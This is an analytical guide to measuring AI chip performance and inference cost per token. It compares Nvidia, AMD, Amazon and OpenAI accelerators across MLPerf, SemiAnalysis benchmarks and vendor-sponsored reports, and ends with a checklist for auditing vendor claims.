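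Chips missing from MLPerf matter less to an analyst measuring progress within one company's line. Nvidia enters every benchmark with each new generation, and its partners run many of the same systems. But a trend based on these results describes Nvidia's chips, and could understate or overstate progress across the whole market.

Companies can be compared only where their entries overlap. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia, AMD and Intel used different configurations, models and scenarios in Inference v6.0, so their results are only partly comparable. AMD did not enter DeepSeek-R1 in that round but did in v6.1, where HardverFokusz.hu reports that a cluster of 512 MI355Xs had the highest total in both the offline and server scenarios.

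AMD's lead on DeepSeek-R1 does not show that its chip is faster, because AMD used 512 GPUs and Nvidia used 288. AMD could match Nvidia's total with 56% of the GB300's speed per GPU. But at SemiAnalysis's hourly costs of $1.50 for the MI355X and $2.31 for the GB300, the MI355X needs 65% of the GB300's speed to match it per dollar. AMD's cluster could therefore have the highest total and still offer less performance per dollar. Llama 2 70B is better for comparing companies because it attracted more entries than any other test in Inference v6.0, as many as 24 according to *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* (Kanter, 2026). However, it is an old model, and a chip's rank on it may not carry over to newer designs.

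Another objection is that engineers tune MLPerf systems far more than most customers can. In Training v6.0, AMD's partners came within 6% of AMD's own results on two language models, which suggests that companies other than the chip's designer can reach similar speeds. But they ran the same small benchmarks, often with the designer's software, and ordinary jobs are much less efficient. Pedersen and colleagues found that even on Nvidia's own clusters, MFU averages 20% to 25%, about half of what the best-tuned runs achieve.

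Tuning therefore distorts each chip's measured speed more than the ratio between two chips' speeds. If ordinary users get half the MLPerf speed from both the GB300 and Rubin, the ratio stays the same. But if they get half from the GB300 and only 40% from Rubin, because the newer chip is harder to use well, Rubin's 1.94-fold advantage on DeepSeek-V3 shrinks to 1.55-fold and its gain per dollar disappears. An analyst who needs the cost of a training run should use an MFU from comparable real projects, and use MLPerf only to estimate how much faster a new chip would be.

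## Measuring inference cost as tokens per dollar at a fixed latency

Companies that serve AI models sell tokens, so they often compare chips by the cost of producing a million tokens. MLPerf Inference gives one throughput figure per scenario, but an operator can choose among many combinations of throughput and response speed, each with its own cost per token. Analysts therefore have to compare chips at the same response speed, and the ranking can reverse at a different speed.

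The arithmetic is simple:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost per chip × 1,000,000 / (tokens per second per chip × 3,600)

SemiAnalysis puts the ownership cost of the GB300 at $2.31 an hour. At that rate, a chip that processes 5,000 tokens per second costs $0.13 per million tokens, or 7.8 million tokens per dollar. If the same chip processes 500 tokens per second, it costs $1.28 per million, or 0.78 million tokens per dollar.

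### Why one chip has many costs per token

Adding users lowers the cost per token because a chip costs about the same per hour however many people use it, and each read of the parameters serves every user. But the chip also has to read each user's key-value (KV) cache, which stores intermediate results from earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. With more users, each round of reading takes longer, which lowers interactivity, the number of tokens per second each user receives.

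A model in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* can be used to calculate both effects. It describes a GB200 NVL72 rack running Kimi K2.6, a language model with a trillion parameters, in FP4. Users send prompts of 8,000 tokens and receive answers of 1,000. In each round, the rack reads 500 gigabytes of parameters and about 0.28 gigabytes of cache per user, at a peak rate of 576,000 gigabytes per second. Epoch AI calibrated the model on 111 benchmark runs and estimated that real systems reach 30% of that rate and lose another 5 milliseconds per round. This gives

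seconds per token = (500 + 0.28 × users) / (0.3 × 576,000) + 0.005

The table applies the formula at SemiAnalysis's ownership cost of $1.86 per GPU-hour.

| Users per GPU | Tokens per second per user | Tokens per second per GPU | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | 125 | $4.14 |
| 10 | 110 | 1,100 | $0.47 |
| 50 | 73 | 3,640 | $0.14 |

Going from one user per GPU to ten slows each user by 12% and cuts the cost by 89%. Going from ten to 50 slows each user by another 34% and cuts the cost by a further 70%. The calculation assumes that the chips process new prompts with arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle. Once that capacity runs out, adding users only makes everyone's answers slower. Longer prompts use it up sooner. In Epoch AI's idealized version of the model, the capacity runs out with 85% fewer users when prompts are 25,000 tokens long instead of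 8,000.

Measured curves can be even steeper at high speeds. In an example from SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising interactivity from 25 to 260 tokens per second cut throughput per GPU from 5,900 to 200, so each token cost about 30 times as much.

To draw such a curve, an analyst tests many configurations and keeps the Pareto frontier, the configurations that no other beats on both throughput and interactivity. In *Inference Economics of Language Models*, Erdil (2025) calculates similar frontiers from theory, using a chip's arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth, network bandwidth and delays.

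Better software can extend the frontier without new hardware. An eight-GPU B200 server has enough memory bandwidth to give a single user about 3,000 tokens per second on the model GLM-5 in FP4, but delays in starting and synchronizing each step keep ordinary software far below that. SemiAnalysis tested TileRT, a program that removes many of these delays. Running in FP8 on B200s, TileRT gave one user 340 tokens per second, while a GB300 system running conventional software in FP4 gave each of 12 users 154 tokens per second. At the ownership costs used here, the B200s cost $3.00 per million tokens, 12% more than the GB300s at $2.67, for more than twice the speed per user.

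### Long prompts and cached context

Users also wait for the first token while their request queues and the system processes the prompt. This time to first token is separate from interactivity, since a system can start late and then generate quickly. If the same GPUs process prompts and generate tokens, each task interrupts the other. Some operators therefore use "disaggregated" serving, which gives each task its own group of GPUs.

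Whether disaggregation helps depends on the latency targets. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) summarizes research on the TaiChi serving system. The researchers found that shared GPUs work better when the first token must arrive quickly but later ones can be slower, and separate groups work better in the opposite case.

Prompts become very long when an AI agent resends its whole conversation with each request. *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* (Faisal, 2026) describes a dataset of 393 coding sessions in which the median request had about 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. A system that keeps the KV cache from earlier requests only has to process the new input. If it can reuse 99.2% of the input, which SemiAnalysis gives as the theoretical median for this kind of work, it must process about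 1,100 tokens. If it reuses 95%, it must process 7,100, more than six times as many.

Even with perfect cache reuse, long conversations are expensive because the chip still has to read the cache for each token it generates. By the formula above, ten users per GPU with 142,000 tokens of context would each get about 37 tokens per second instead of 110, and the cost per output token would triple.

The caches also take up a lot of memory. Nexithon Technologies reports that WEKA, a data storage company, and Nebius, a cloud company, tested 512 simultaneous coding sessions on eight B300s. With only the GPUs' own memory, 60% of the prompt processing repeated earlier work. Adding shared flash storage for the caches raised output per GPU-hour 3.7-fold and increased the share of requests that produced a first token within five seconds from 44% to 97%. WEKA has an interest in this result, but the test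 shows that a chip's cost per token can depend heavily on equipment outside the chip.

### From InferenceMAX to AgentX

SemiAnalysis launched its inference benchmark, InferenceMAX, in October 2025. As Chen and colleagues explain, it ran every night on hundreds of Nvidia and AMD chips because software updates quickly made one-time results obsolete. The first version used three models (Llama 3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B) and three kinds of request:

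- 1,024 input and 1,024 output tokens, to represent chat
- 1,024 input and 8,192 output tokens, for reasoning
- 8,192 input and 1,024 output tokens, for summarizing

For each combination, SemiAnalysis varied the number of simultaneous requests and how the model was split among chips, then plotted the Pareto frontier. It calculated the cost per token by dividing hourly costs from its own cost-of-ownership model by throughput.

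The prompts were random sequences of tokens, which prevented the systems from reusing cached context. This made the tests easier to compare but unlike the work of agents. Nvidia had also included a warm-up phase before its DeepSeek runs, while AMD had not realized that the rules allowed one. After discussing this with both companies, SemiAnalysis banned warm-ups and made the runs up to five times as long to reduce the effect of slow starts.

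The second version, InferenceX v2, followed in February 2026. It used nearly 1,000 GPUs and added the B300, the GB300 and more tests of disaggregated serving. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) found that AMD's MI355X was competitive with Nvidia's B200 in disaggregated serving with FP8, but fell well behind in FP4. They blame AMD's software, in which techniques that work well separately often work poorly together. A result from a simple configuration may therefore not predict a chip's cost in a more advanced one.

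The AgentX benchmark, released in August 2026, replays real sessions with coding agents, including tool calls, pauses and bursts of work by subagents. Conversations can reach a million tokens. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that SemiAnalysis spent more than $3 million on the dataset and runs the tests on over 1,000 chips. SemiAnalysis checks the accuracy of every result and mostly uses publicly available software settings, so customers should be able to get similar performance. Engineers have already used AgentX to guide more than 70 changes to open-source serving software. SemiAnalysis expects most of these changes to help real users, but workloads that differ from AgentX may benefit less.

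The benchmark now covers chips missing from MLPerf, including Google's TPU v7 and Amazon's Trainium3. In November 2026, *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) reported that Trainium3 delivered more performance per dollar of TCO than every other chip except Nvidia's Rubin, at every level of interactivity tested. Its time to first token was weaker. Faisal puts Trainium3's largest advantage over the GB300 at 2.28-fold, in preview results. Part of this comes from Amazon's low supply costs, so customers who rent Trainium3 from Amazon may see a smaller advantage.

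### A reversal on Kimi K2.5

SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T* compares Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 with AMD's MI355X on a Kimi model. Both run the model in FP4 with about 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens per request. The GB200 costs $1.86 per hour and the MI355X costs $1.50. The table also shows the throughput implied by each cost, counting both input and output tokens.

| Tokens per second per user | GB200, cost per million tokens | MI355X, cost per million tokens | GB200, tokens per second per GPU | MI355X, tokens per second per GPU |
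|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $0.039 | $0.132 | 13,200 | 3,200 |
| 74 | $0.075 | $0.184 | 6,900 | 2,300 |
| 99 | $0.334 | $0.258 | 1,500 | 1,600 |

At 50 tokens per second per user, the MI355X costs 3.4 times as much per token as the GB200, but at 99 it costs 23% less. The MI355X's throughput roughly halves between those speeds, while the GB200's falls by nearly 90%. If the cost ratio changes at a steady percentage rate between 74 and 99 tokens per second, the two chips cost the same per token at about 93.

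SemiAnalysis interpolated these costs from nearby measurements. It also warns that its figures for disaggregated systems count only the GPUs that process prompts or only those that generate tokens, which makes such systems look cheaper than they are. If this affects only the GB200, correcting it would widen AMD's lead at 99 tokens per second. At 50 tokens per second, the correction would reverse the result only if SemiAnalysis had counted less than 30% of the GB200s in use.

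SemiAnalysis describes the GB200 as "237% cheaper" than the MI355X at 50 tokens per second, but a cost cannot fall by more than 100%. The MI355X costs about 237% more than the GB200, which makes the GB200 about 70% cheaper.

A similar reversal occurs between two Nvidia systems with closely related chips. Patel and colleagues found that at 60 tokens per second per user, each GPU in a GB200 NVL72 produced almost three times as many tokens as a B200 in an eight-GPU server. At 130 tokens per second per user, the GB200 had almost no advantage in throughput and cost more per token. The NVL72 closely connects 72 GPUs, which helps when many users share a model spread across them. At high interactivity, eight GPUs can handle the smaller groups of users, so the larger network raises the cost without adding much speed.

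### Whether a free chip could still cost more

Tokens from a slow chip could cost more than tokens from a fast one even if the slow chip were free, because the owner would still pay for the rest of the server, the building and electricity. The Kimi K2.5 results provide a way to test this for the MI355X.

At 50 tokens per second per user, an MI355X processes 11.4 million tokens an hour. Even if the chip were free, its other costs would have to be $0.44 an hour or less to match the GB200's $0.039 per million tokens.

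SemiAnalysis says that data center space and electricity usually make up less than 20% of ownership cost, or up to $0.30 an hour here. Most of the other $1.20 pays for the server. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2023 that parts other than the GPUs made up 28% of the price of an H100 server. Applying that share to the $1.20 adds $0.34, which brings the total for space, electricity and these parts to $0.64 an hour.

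| Tokens per second per user | MI355X with a free chip, per million tokens | GB200 at full cost, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $0.056 | $0.039 |
| 74 | $0.079 | $0.075 |
| 99 | $0.110 | $0.334 |

A free MI355X chip would still be more expensive than the GB200 at 50 tokens per second, about equal at 74 and much cheaper at 99, where the MI355X is already cheaper at full price. If AMD gave away the whole server rather than just the chip, only the $0.30 for space and electricity would remain, and the cost at 50 tokens per second would fall to $0.026 per million tokens, less than the GB200's.

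### MLPerf Endpoints

MLCommons published the first results from MLPerf Endpoints in November 2026. The suite tests services at many levels of concurrency, the number of requests they handle at once. According to NVIDIA (2026), it uses coding sessions and business workflows in which the median context grows from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to 200,000 by the 300th. The suite compares the model's tool calls with reference values and uses a separate set of programming problems to check that faster serving has not made the model less capable.

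A single throughput record doesn't show how response speed changes with the number of simultaneous requests. Nexithon Technologies gives two results for Rubin systems. With five simultaneous requests, the system produced 804 tokens per second in total, or 161 per request, and 90% of requests received their first token within 0.2 seconds. With 1,536 requests, it produced 48,929 tokens per second in total but only 32 per request, and 90% of requests received their first token within 9.2 seconds.

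A service that guarantees a first token within five seconds would miss that limit for more than 10% of requests at the higher load. The relevant measure for such a service is inference goodput, the number of requests completed per second within all the latency limits. Inference goodput can fall as load increases, even while throughput keeps rising. It differs from training goodput, which measures lost time.

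NVIDIA compares Rubin and the GB300 on the model Kimi K3 at a minimum of 50 tokens per second per user. The last row uses SemiAnalysis's ownership costs of $3.61 an hour for Rubin and $2.31 for the GB300.

| | Rubin (provisional result) | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 32 | 48 |
| Simultaneous requests | 1,024 | 48 |
| Tokens per second per user | 50.4 | 56.2 |
| Tokens per second per GPU | 1,294 | 46 |
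| Cost per million tokens | $0.77 | $13.93 |

On these figures, Rubin delivers 18 times as many tokens per dollar as the GB300, whereas its advantage in NVIDIA's listed MLPerf Inference results for DeepSeek-R1 was only 12%. Most of the difference probably comes from the speed requirement and the longer contexts. The GB300 met the speed requirement while handling only one request per GPU, and its cost per token is very high at that load.

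The two results are also at different speeds, because the benchmark contains a limited number of measured points. The GB300 was 12% faster per user than Rubin, and slowing it to Rubin's speed would raise its throughput. If its throughput falls as steeply with speed as the GB200's did between 74 and 99 tokens per second on Kimi K2.5, the increase would be about 75%, and Rubin's advantage per dollar would then be about tenfold.

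Definitions of interactivity differ too. Nexithon Technologies calculates its per-request figures by dividing total throughput by the number of requests. Applying that method to NVIDIA's Rubin result gives 40 tokens per second per user, not 50. An analyst who mixed the two definitions would compare different points on the curve.

### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

A full set of curves is hard to use in a study of many chips. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which Li introduced in November 2026, instead gives each chip a single score for a fixed set of modeled workloads. The score reflects memory and communication as well as FLOP/s, and its unit is the capacity of one GB300.

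According to Nexithon Technologies, the index gives the GB300 about 25 times the H100's capacity for agentic work, although the GB300's 8-bit arithmetic is only 2.5 times as fast. The GB300 costs 1.97 times as much per hour, so its performance per dollar of TCO is 12.7 times the H100's when measured by the index and 1.27 times when measured by arithmetic speed. If the chips are three years apart, performance per dollar doubles every 0.8 years by the first measure and every 8.8 years by the second.

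The index also reflects the effect of connecting more chips. It gives a GPU in a GB300 NVL72 about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in an eight-GPU server. SemiAnalysis puts the GB300's hourly cost only 2% higher, so its advantage in performance per dollar is nearly as large.

The GB300's measured gains over the H100 vary widely around the index's 25-fold estimate. On DeepSeek-R1, NVIDIA reported that the GB300 was about five times as fast as Hopper systems in the offline scenario of MLPerf Inference, which has no latency limit. Patel and colleagues found gains of up to 65-fold with both chips in FP8, and up to 100-fold with the GB300 in FP4. Such large ratios occur near the highest interactivity the H100 can reach, where its throughput approaches zero, so forecasters should not treat them as typical.

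A single score cannot show this variation, so the index suits buyers only if their workloads resemble the modeled ones. Epoch AI's earlier model, used for the table near the start of this section, is similarly limited because Epoch AI calibrated it only on Kimi K2.5 running on Nvidia's GPUs, and it notes that the designs of leading closed models are mostly unknown. Epoch AI also accounted for delays from communication between chips only through its estimate that systems reach 30% of peak memory bandwidth.

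The choice of model affects estimates of growth. Li found yearly growth of 4.6-fold for agentic inference and 2.6-fold for 8-bit arithmetic, so the index rose 77% a year relative to the same chips' arithmetic speed (4.6/2.6 = 1.77). Epoch AI's earlier model had put growth in inference capacity at 3.4-fold a year, the same as growth in computing capacity, with little difference between short and long contexts. The two studies may cover different periods, but one likely reason for the disagreement is that the earlier model could not fully account for the faster connections between chips in newer systems.

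### Conditions to hold fixed

Before comparing two costs per token, an analyst should check that both were measured with the same model, number format, output quality, prompt and output lengths, caching, speculative decoding, latency target and method of counting tokens. The software should also date from the same period.

Two services that offer the same model can differ in output quality, so a lower cost per token may come from a worse product. In Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026), 24 of 103 commercial services scored significantly below a reference copy that the company ran itself. Providers can cut costs by using shorter number formats or limiting the length of answers, and some have software bugs.

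Request length can matter more than the choice of chip. Epoch AI estimates that the world's Blackwell GPUs could generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second running a model like Kimi K2.6, a 40-fold range that depends on context length.

Speculative decoding can triple the speed of token generation, according to Epoch AI, but it doesn't speed up prompt processing, so total throughput rises only 1.6- to 2-fold. The gain depends on how easily a small model can predict the text, so tests on random tokens may measure it inaccurately.

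Analysts should specify whether the latency target applies to the average request or to slower ones. AgentX results often use the 90th percentile, which reflects slow requests more than an average does.

Software can change a ranking within weeks. Patel and colleagues found that the MI355X's throughput on DeepSeek-R1 in FP4 almost doubled in less than two months at the same interactivity, while the older H200's throughput did not change in four months. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) reports that the B200's peak throughput on an AgentX test was three times as high with the company's own software as with vLLM, a widely used program.

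The stated cost depends heavily on whether the count includes input tokens. The GB200's $0.039 per million tokens on Kimi K2.5 counts both input and output tokens. With eight input tokens for every output token, dividing the same total cost by output tokens alone gives $0.35 per million. For the median AgentX request, which has 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens, counting only output tokens makes the cost per token about 320 times higher.

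## Checking benchmark comparisons made or paid for by vendors

Chip companies choose which benchmark results to publish and what to compare them with. Every number in a comparison can be accurate and the ratio between them still misleading, because the two chips ran under different conditions. This can happen in several ways:

- The vendor tunes the software on its own chip and runs default software on the rival's.
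- The chips use different number formats or decoding methods. Patel and colleagues found that multi-token prediction, a form of speculative decoding built into the model, cut the cost of running DeepSeek-R1 from $0.251 to $0.057 per million tokens on the same hardware.
- The number of simultaneous requests suits one chip's memory. Lewis, Fellows and Moccari (2026), in *AMD Instinct MI355X GPU platform vs NVIDIA HGX B200 GPU platform*, ran Kimi K2.6 on both chips. The MI355X's throughput ranged from 24% below the B200's, with four requests, to 96% above it, with 256.
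- The latency target is one that the rival can barely meet.
- The two results come from different months. AMD (2026) reports that software work made the MI355X more than 100 times as fast on DeepSeek V4 in less than a month.
- The comparison sets a rack against a server. Chips in a GB300 rack exchange data over nine times as fast as chips in separate B300 servers, so the result reflects the network as well as the chip.
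- The headline is an "up to" figure, taken from the point on the curve where the ratio is largest.

### AMD and Nvidia in December 2023

AMD launched the MI300X on December 6, 2023. AMD (2023) claimed that a server with eight MI300Xs had up to 1.6 times the throughput of one with eight H100s on BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters. A model this large suits a chip with a lot of memory. In a 16-bit format, BLOOM occupies 352 gigabytes, which leaves 288 gigabytes free on eight H100s and 1,184 on eight MI300Xs. The extra space lets AMD's server handle more users at once.

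Nvidia replied that AMD had not used optimized software on the H100, and published its own results with TensorRT-LLM, its program for running language models. According to TweakTown's *AMD MI300X vs NVIDIA H100 battle heats up*, Nvidia claimed that a properly tested H100 was twice as fast.

On December 15, AMD (2023) objected to Nvidia's comparison on three grounds. Nvidia had run the H100 with TensorRT-LLM instead of vLLM, which AMD had used in its tests. It had compared the H100 in FP8 with the MI300X in FP16. It had also converted AMD's latency figures into throughput, which a reader on Nvidia's forum also criticized. AMD said it had recorded its original data in November, before Nvidia's software update, and reported that its lead had since grown.

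Both companies had a point. TensorRT-LLM was open source, so H100 customers could use it, and a test without it understated the performance they could get. But switching from FP16 to FP8 could alone account for a twofold advantage.

In August 2024, AMD submitted the MI300X to MLPerf, where each company tunes its own entry. Tom's Hardware's *AMD posts first Instinct MI300X MLPerf benchmark results* gives 23,512 tokens per second for eight MI300Xs on Llama 2 70B and 24,323 for eight H100s, a difference of 3%. This result supports neither company's claim of a large lead, though it does not refute AMD's original figure, which was for BLOOM, a larger model.

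### Nvidia's "30x" and "50x" claims

In March 2024, Jensen Huang claimed that the GB200 NVL72 would deliver up to 30 times the inference performance of the previous Hopper generation. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, took this figure apart in an appendix to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). It divided the gain by 2 because Nvidia ran Blackwell in FP4 and Hopper in FP8, by 3.5 because Nvidia's Hopper chips lost speed when a job spread beyond eight of them, and by 2.5 because Blackwell costs more:

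30 / (2 × 3.5 × 2.5) = 1.7

The method is useful because readers can replace any factor they doubt, and two of the factors are doubtful. The network adjustment assumes that a buyer could link many Hopper chips as tightly as Nvidia links Blackwells. Nvidia once advertised a system that did this, but IFP acknowledges that the system no longer appears to be on sale. The price adjustment also looks too large. IFP's own median rental prices are $35.40 an hour for eight B200s and $22.58 for eight H200s, a ratio of 1.6. Removing the network adjustment and using this price ratio raises Blackwell's advantage from 1.7-fold to 9.4-fold.

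IFP also estimates that Blackwell delivers 2.5 to 5 times the performance per dollar of Hopper chips with ordinary networking when running large mixture-of-experts models at typical commercial speeds. It bases this estimate on conversations with unnamed industry experts.

Later measurements were more favorable to Nvidia. In February 2026, Patel and colleagues reported gains of up to 100-fold for Blackwell over the H100 on DeepSeek-R1 and concluded that Huang had promised too little. Their baseline was strong because the H100s used disaggregated serving and spread the model's experts over many chips.

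In a post on its own blog, Nvidia used SemiAnalysis's benchmark data to claim that the GB300 NVL72 delivered up to 50 times Hopper's throughput per megawatt and up to 35 times lower cost per token. *NVIDIA*, an article on the trade site Converge Digest, credited the post to a "SemiAnalysis author", so readers could easily have mistaken Nvidia's interpretation for SemiAnalysis's.

The 35-fold figure is within the measured range but applies to only part of the market. Patel and colleagues put Blackwell's gain in tokens per dollar at 65-fold when each user receives 116 tokens per second, and at 9.7-fold when each receives 40. A typical company selling access to DeepSeek-R1 through the marketplace OpenRouter delivered about 35 tokens per second. At that speed, a provider should expect a gain of less than tenfold. NVIDIA specifies that the largest cost reduction occurs at low latency, where coding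 agents operate.

According to the same post, the GB200's cost per token is a tenth of Hopper's, and the GB300 has up to a 1.5-fold advantage over the GB200 on long prompts. Multiplied together, these give at most a 15-fold advantage over Hopper, so much of the 35-fold figure must come from a different operating point or newer software.

AMD's *The Many Aspects of Inference Performance* (2026) objects to the version of the claim that Nvidia presented in March 2026, which also showed competitors' chips. Nvidia had used FP4, multi-token prediction set to three tokens, and short prompts, and AMD argued that each choice favored the GB300. AMD redrew the comparison in FP8 without multi-token prediction, and the MI355X then cost less per token than the GB300 at 60 or more tokens per second per user.

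AMD used the same settings for both chips, but those settings turned off features that GB300 customers can use. According to Patel and colleagues, leading AI labs use FP4 with disaggregated serving, a combination in which the MI355X had fallen well behind. AMD also claimed a lead in FP4 above 80 tokens per second, but only over a GB300 running the open-source program SGLang. Buyers need a comparison that gives each chip the best settings its customers can use without losing output quality.

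### How much of Jalapeño's advantage remains per dollar

*Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (OpenAI, August 2026) reports that OpenAI's inference chip has 1.5 to 1.9 times the peak throughput per kilowatt of Nvidia's Blackwell systems on three models. Each request had about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. OpenAI compared Jalapeño with the GB200 on GPT-OSS-120B and with the GB300 on DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2.5.

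TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* objects that measuring per kilowatt favors Jalapeño, which is rated at 700 watts, over rivals rated at 1,200 and 1,400. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Jalapeno chip outperformed the GB300 on power and speed* adds that the results are OpenAI's own and leave out Nvidia's newer Rubin. OpenAI answers that power is a more useful basis for comparison than the number of chips. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, support this choice, arguing that a shortage of data center power limits OpenAI more than its budget does.

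For price-performance, the results need converting into dollars:

advantage per dollar = advantage per kilowatt × (Jalapeño's watts / rival's watts) × (rival's hourly cost / Jalapeño's hourly cost)

SemiAnalysis's ownership costs are $1.47 an hour for Jalapeño, $1.86 for the GB200 and $2.31 for the GB300. On DeepSeek-R1, Jalapeño processed 19,641 tokens per second per kilowatt and the GB300 processed 11,781, a ratio of 1.67:

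1.67 × (700 / 1,400) × (2.31 / 1.47) = 1.31

| Jalapeño's peak throughput (rival = 1) | GPT-OSS-120B, against GB200 | DeepSeek-R1, against GB300 | Kimi K2.5, against GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per kilowatt of rated chip power | 1.90 | 1.67 | 1.53 |
| Per chip | 1.11 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Per dollar of ownership cost | 1.40 | 1.31 | 1.21 |

Jalapeño is slower per chip than the GB300 but cheaper per token. Part of that advantage exists because OpenAI pays Broadcom's profit margin instead of Nvidia's higher one. The cost is also an estimate for a chip that OpenAI has not yet produced in volume.

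None of these tests used multi-token prediction, which Nvidia's customers commonly use. TechRadar reports that Jalapeño's lead per kilowatt falls to about 1.5-fold against a GB300 using it. Its lead per dollar would then be about 1.2-fold. Shan and colleagues find that Jalapeño and Rubin produce almost the same number of output tokens per dollar. Rubin used speculative decoding in that comparison and Jalapeño did not, so Jalapeño could move ahead once OpenAI adds it, though Rubin's software is also likely to improve.

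OpenAI's largest figures come from the highest speeds per user, at which the GB300 can serve very few users. At 169 tokens per second per user, the GB300's highest measured speed on DeepSeek-R1, Jalapeño produced 104 times as many tokens per kilowatt. On Kimi K2.5, Jalapeño's lead was 1.5-fold at peak throughput, more than ninefold over the next-best chip at 100 tokens per second per user, and 56-fold at 182.

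### Opposite conclusions from Signal65

The research firm Signal65 has published opposite findings about the same two chips. Using data from December 2025, it found a nearly threefold lead for Nvidia's B200 over AMD's MI355X on GPT-OSS-120B at 100 tokens per second per user, and a 6.6-fold lead at 250. In tests from June and July 2026, Lewis and colleagues at Signal65 found the MI355X ahead on that model at every load, with a median advantage of 1.3-fold.

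Lewis and colleagues disclose that AMD commissioned the July report. AMD also commissioned an earlier study, *AMD Instinct MI355X*, for which Signal65 tested the chip in AMD's labs and compared the results with those Nvidia had published for the B200. The text of the report that favors Nvidia does not mention a sponsor.

The findings differ partly because the December comparison holds the speed per user fixed, while the July one holds the number of requests fixed. AMD's software also changed, from vLLM to AMD's own program, ATOM. The B200's results changed too. With about 1,000 input and 8,000 output tokens, its peak fell from over 14,000 tokens per second in December to 9,538 in July. Seven months of software development should not have made it slower, so the July setup probably held it back, possibly because Signal65 ran each copy of the model on a single GPU, with at most 256 requests.

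The MI355X's peak rose from about 8,500 to 19,298 over the same period. The new peak is twice the B200's July peak but only 1.4 times its December peak. AMD's improvement therefore looks real, but using the B200's July peak as the baseline exaggerates AMD's lead.

For the other two models, the MI355X ran a newer, pre-release version of vLLM than the B200 did. Lewis and colleagues also made choices that worked against the sponsor. They excluded a slow first run on the B200, and they measured the B200 on GPT-OSS-120B with a script that gives readings 5% to 17% higher.

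The prices matter more than any of this. The July report uses average rental prices of $4.71 an hour for the MI355X and $7.80 for the B200. The two averages include different providers, with TensorWave's low price counted only in the MI355X average and RunPod's price only in the B200 average. Oracle and Vultr rent out both chips, so their prices give a fairer comparison. The table multiplies the median speed ratios, 1.30 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.86 for Kimi K2.6, by different price ratios.

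| Price basis | B200's price relative to MI355X's | MI355X's tokens per dollar, GPT-OSS-120B (B200 = 1) | MI355X's tokens per dollar, Kimi K2.6 (B200 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal65's averages | 1.66 | 2.15 | 1.42 |
| Oracle | 1.63 | 2.12 | 1.40 |
| Vultr | 1.35 | 1.76 | 1.16 |
| Hyperscaler's ownership cost | 1.15 | 1.50 | 0.99 |

AMD's advantage on GPT-OSS-120B holds at every price, though it shrinks by 30% at ownership costs. On Kimi K2.6, the advantage disappears for a hyperscaler that buys its own chips. Readers can work this out because Signal65 published its raw results and prices. A sponsored report that includes this data can be more useful than an independent one that gives only a headline result. Similarly, Principled Technologies' *AMD Instinct GPU MLPerf Inference results* (2026), also commissioned by AMD, relies on MLPerf results that anyone can look up.

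### What independent testers depend on

Independent testers also need help from vendors. For InferenceX, Nvidia gave SemiAnalysis access to GB300 racks and to servers with every GPU Nvidia had produced in four years. Nvidia's engineers helped optimize settings for both Blackwell and Hopper, and dozens of AMD engineers contributed code and fixed bugs. Patel and colleagues disclose this support and name many of the people involved.

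This arrangement makes it more likely that each chip runs well, but it lets Nvidia influence both sides of a comparison between its own chip generations. Nvidia has more to gain from tuning Blackwell, which it wants to sell, than Hopper. Patel and colleagues say the H200 didn't improve over four months because it was already close to its theoretical limit, but less effort on the older chip would produce the same pattern.

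SemiAnalysis publishes the benchmark's code and full results, so outsiders can see the software version and settings behind each point, rerun the tests on rented chips and choose other points on the curve, as AMD did when it redrew Nvidia's comparison. They cannot check the hourly costs in the same way, because SemiAnalysis sells the model behind them.

Open code also helps little with a chip that nobody else can use. OpenAI supplied all the numbers for its Jalapeño chip. SemiAnalysis staff verified the InferenceX runs in OpenAI's lab and confirmed that the chip's accuracy on a set of math problems matched Nvidia's, but they did not run the full suite. Nvidia had not allowed similar tests of Rubin, so Shan and colleagues used figures published by Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave. They disclose these limits and call the comparison with Blackwell "somewhat incomplete and unfair", though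 their headline is "Better Than Nvidia Blackwell".

### The case for tuned results

Vendors argue that tuned results show what a customer can achieve, and that default software understates a chip's performance. This argument is persuasive when customers can get the tuned software and use it. Patel and colleagues report that TensorRT-LLM generates billions of tokens an hour for companies such as Together AI. In February 2026 they found no customers using AMD's ATOM in production, partly because it lacked features such as disaggregated serving. ATOM may have improved by July, when Signal65 used it for the GPT-OSS-120B tests, but a buyer should check whether it has before relying on that result.

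A vendor's own software is not always the fastest on its chips. Lewis and colleagues found that vLLM had 1.1 to 2 times the throughput of Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM when running the model Qwen3-Next-80B on Nvidia's B200. A fair test therefore has to include several inference programs on each chip.

### An audit list

- Check that both chips ran the best software available to customers on the same date. AMD's H100 results in 2023 lacked Nvidia's newest optimizations.
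- Compare the rival's result with its best earlier one. The B200's peak in Signal65's July tests was about a third below its December peak.
- Match output quality, and note any difference in number format or speculative decoding. Nvidia compared FP8 with FP16 in 2023, and FP4 with FP8 in 2026.
- Recalculate the ratio at the response speed you need. Blackwell's gain over Hopper in tokens per dollar ranged from 9.7-fold to 65-fold.
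- Convert results per chip or per kilowatt into results per dollar. Jalapeño's lead of 1.5- to 1.9-fold per kilowatt became 1.2- to 1.4-fold.
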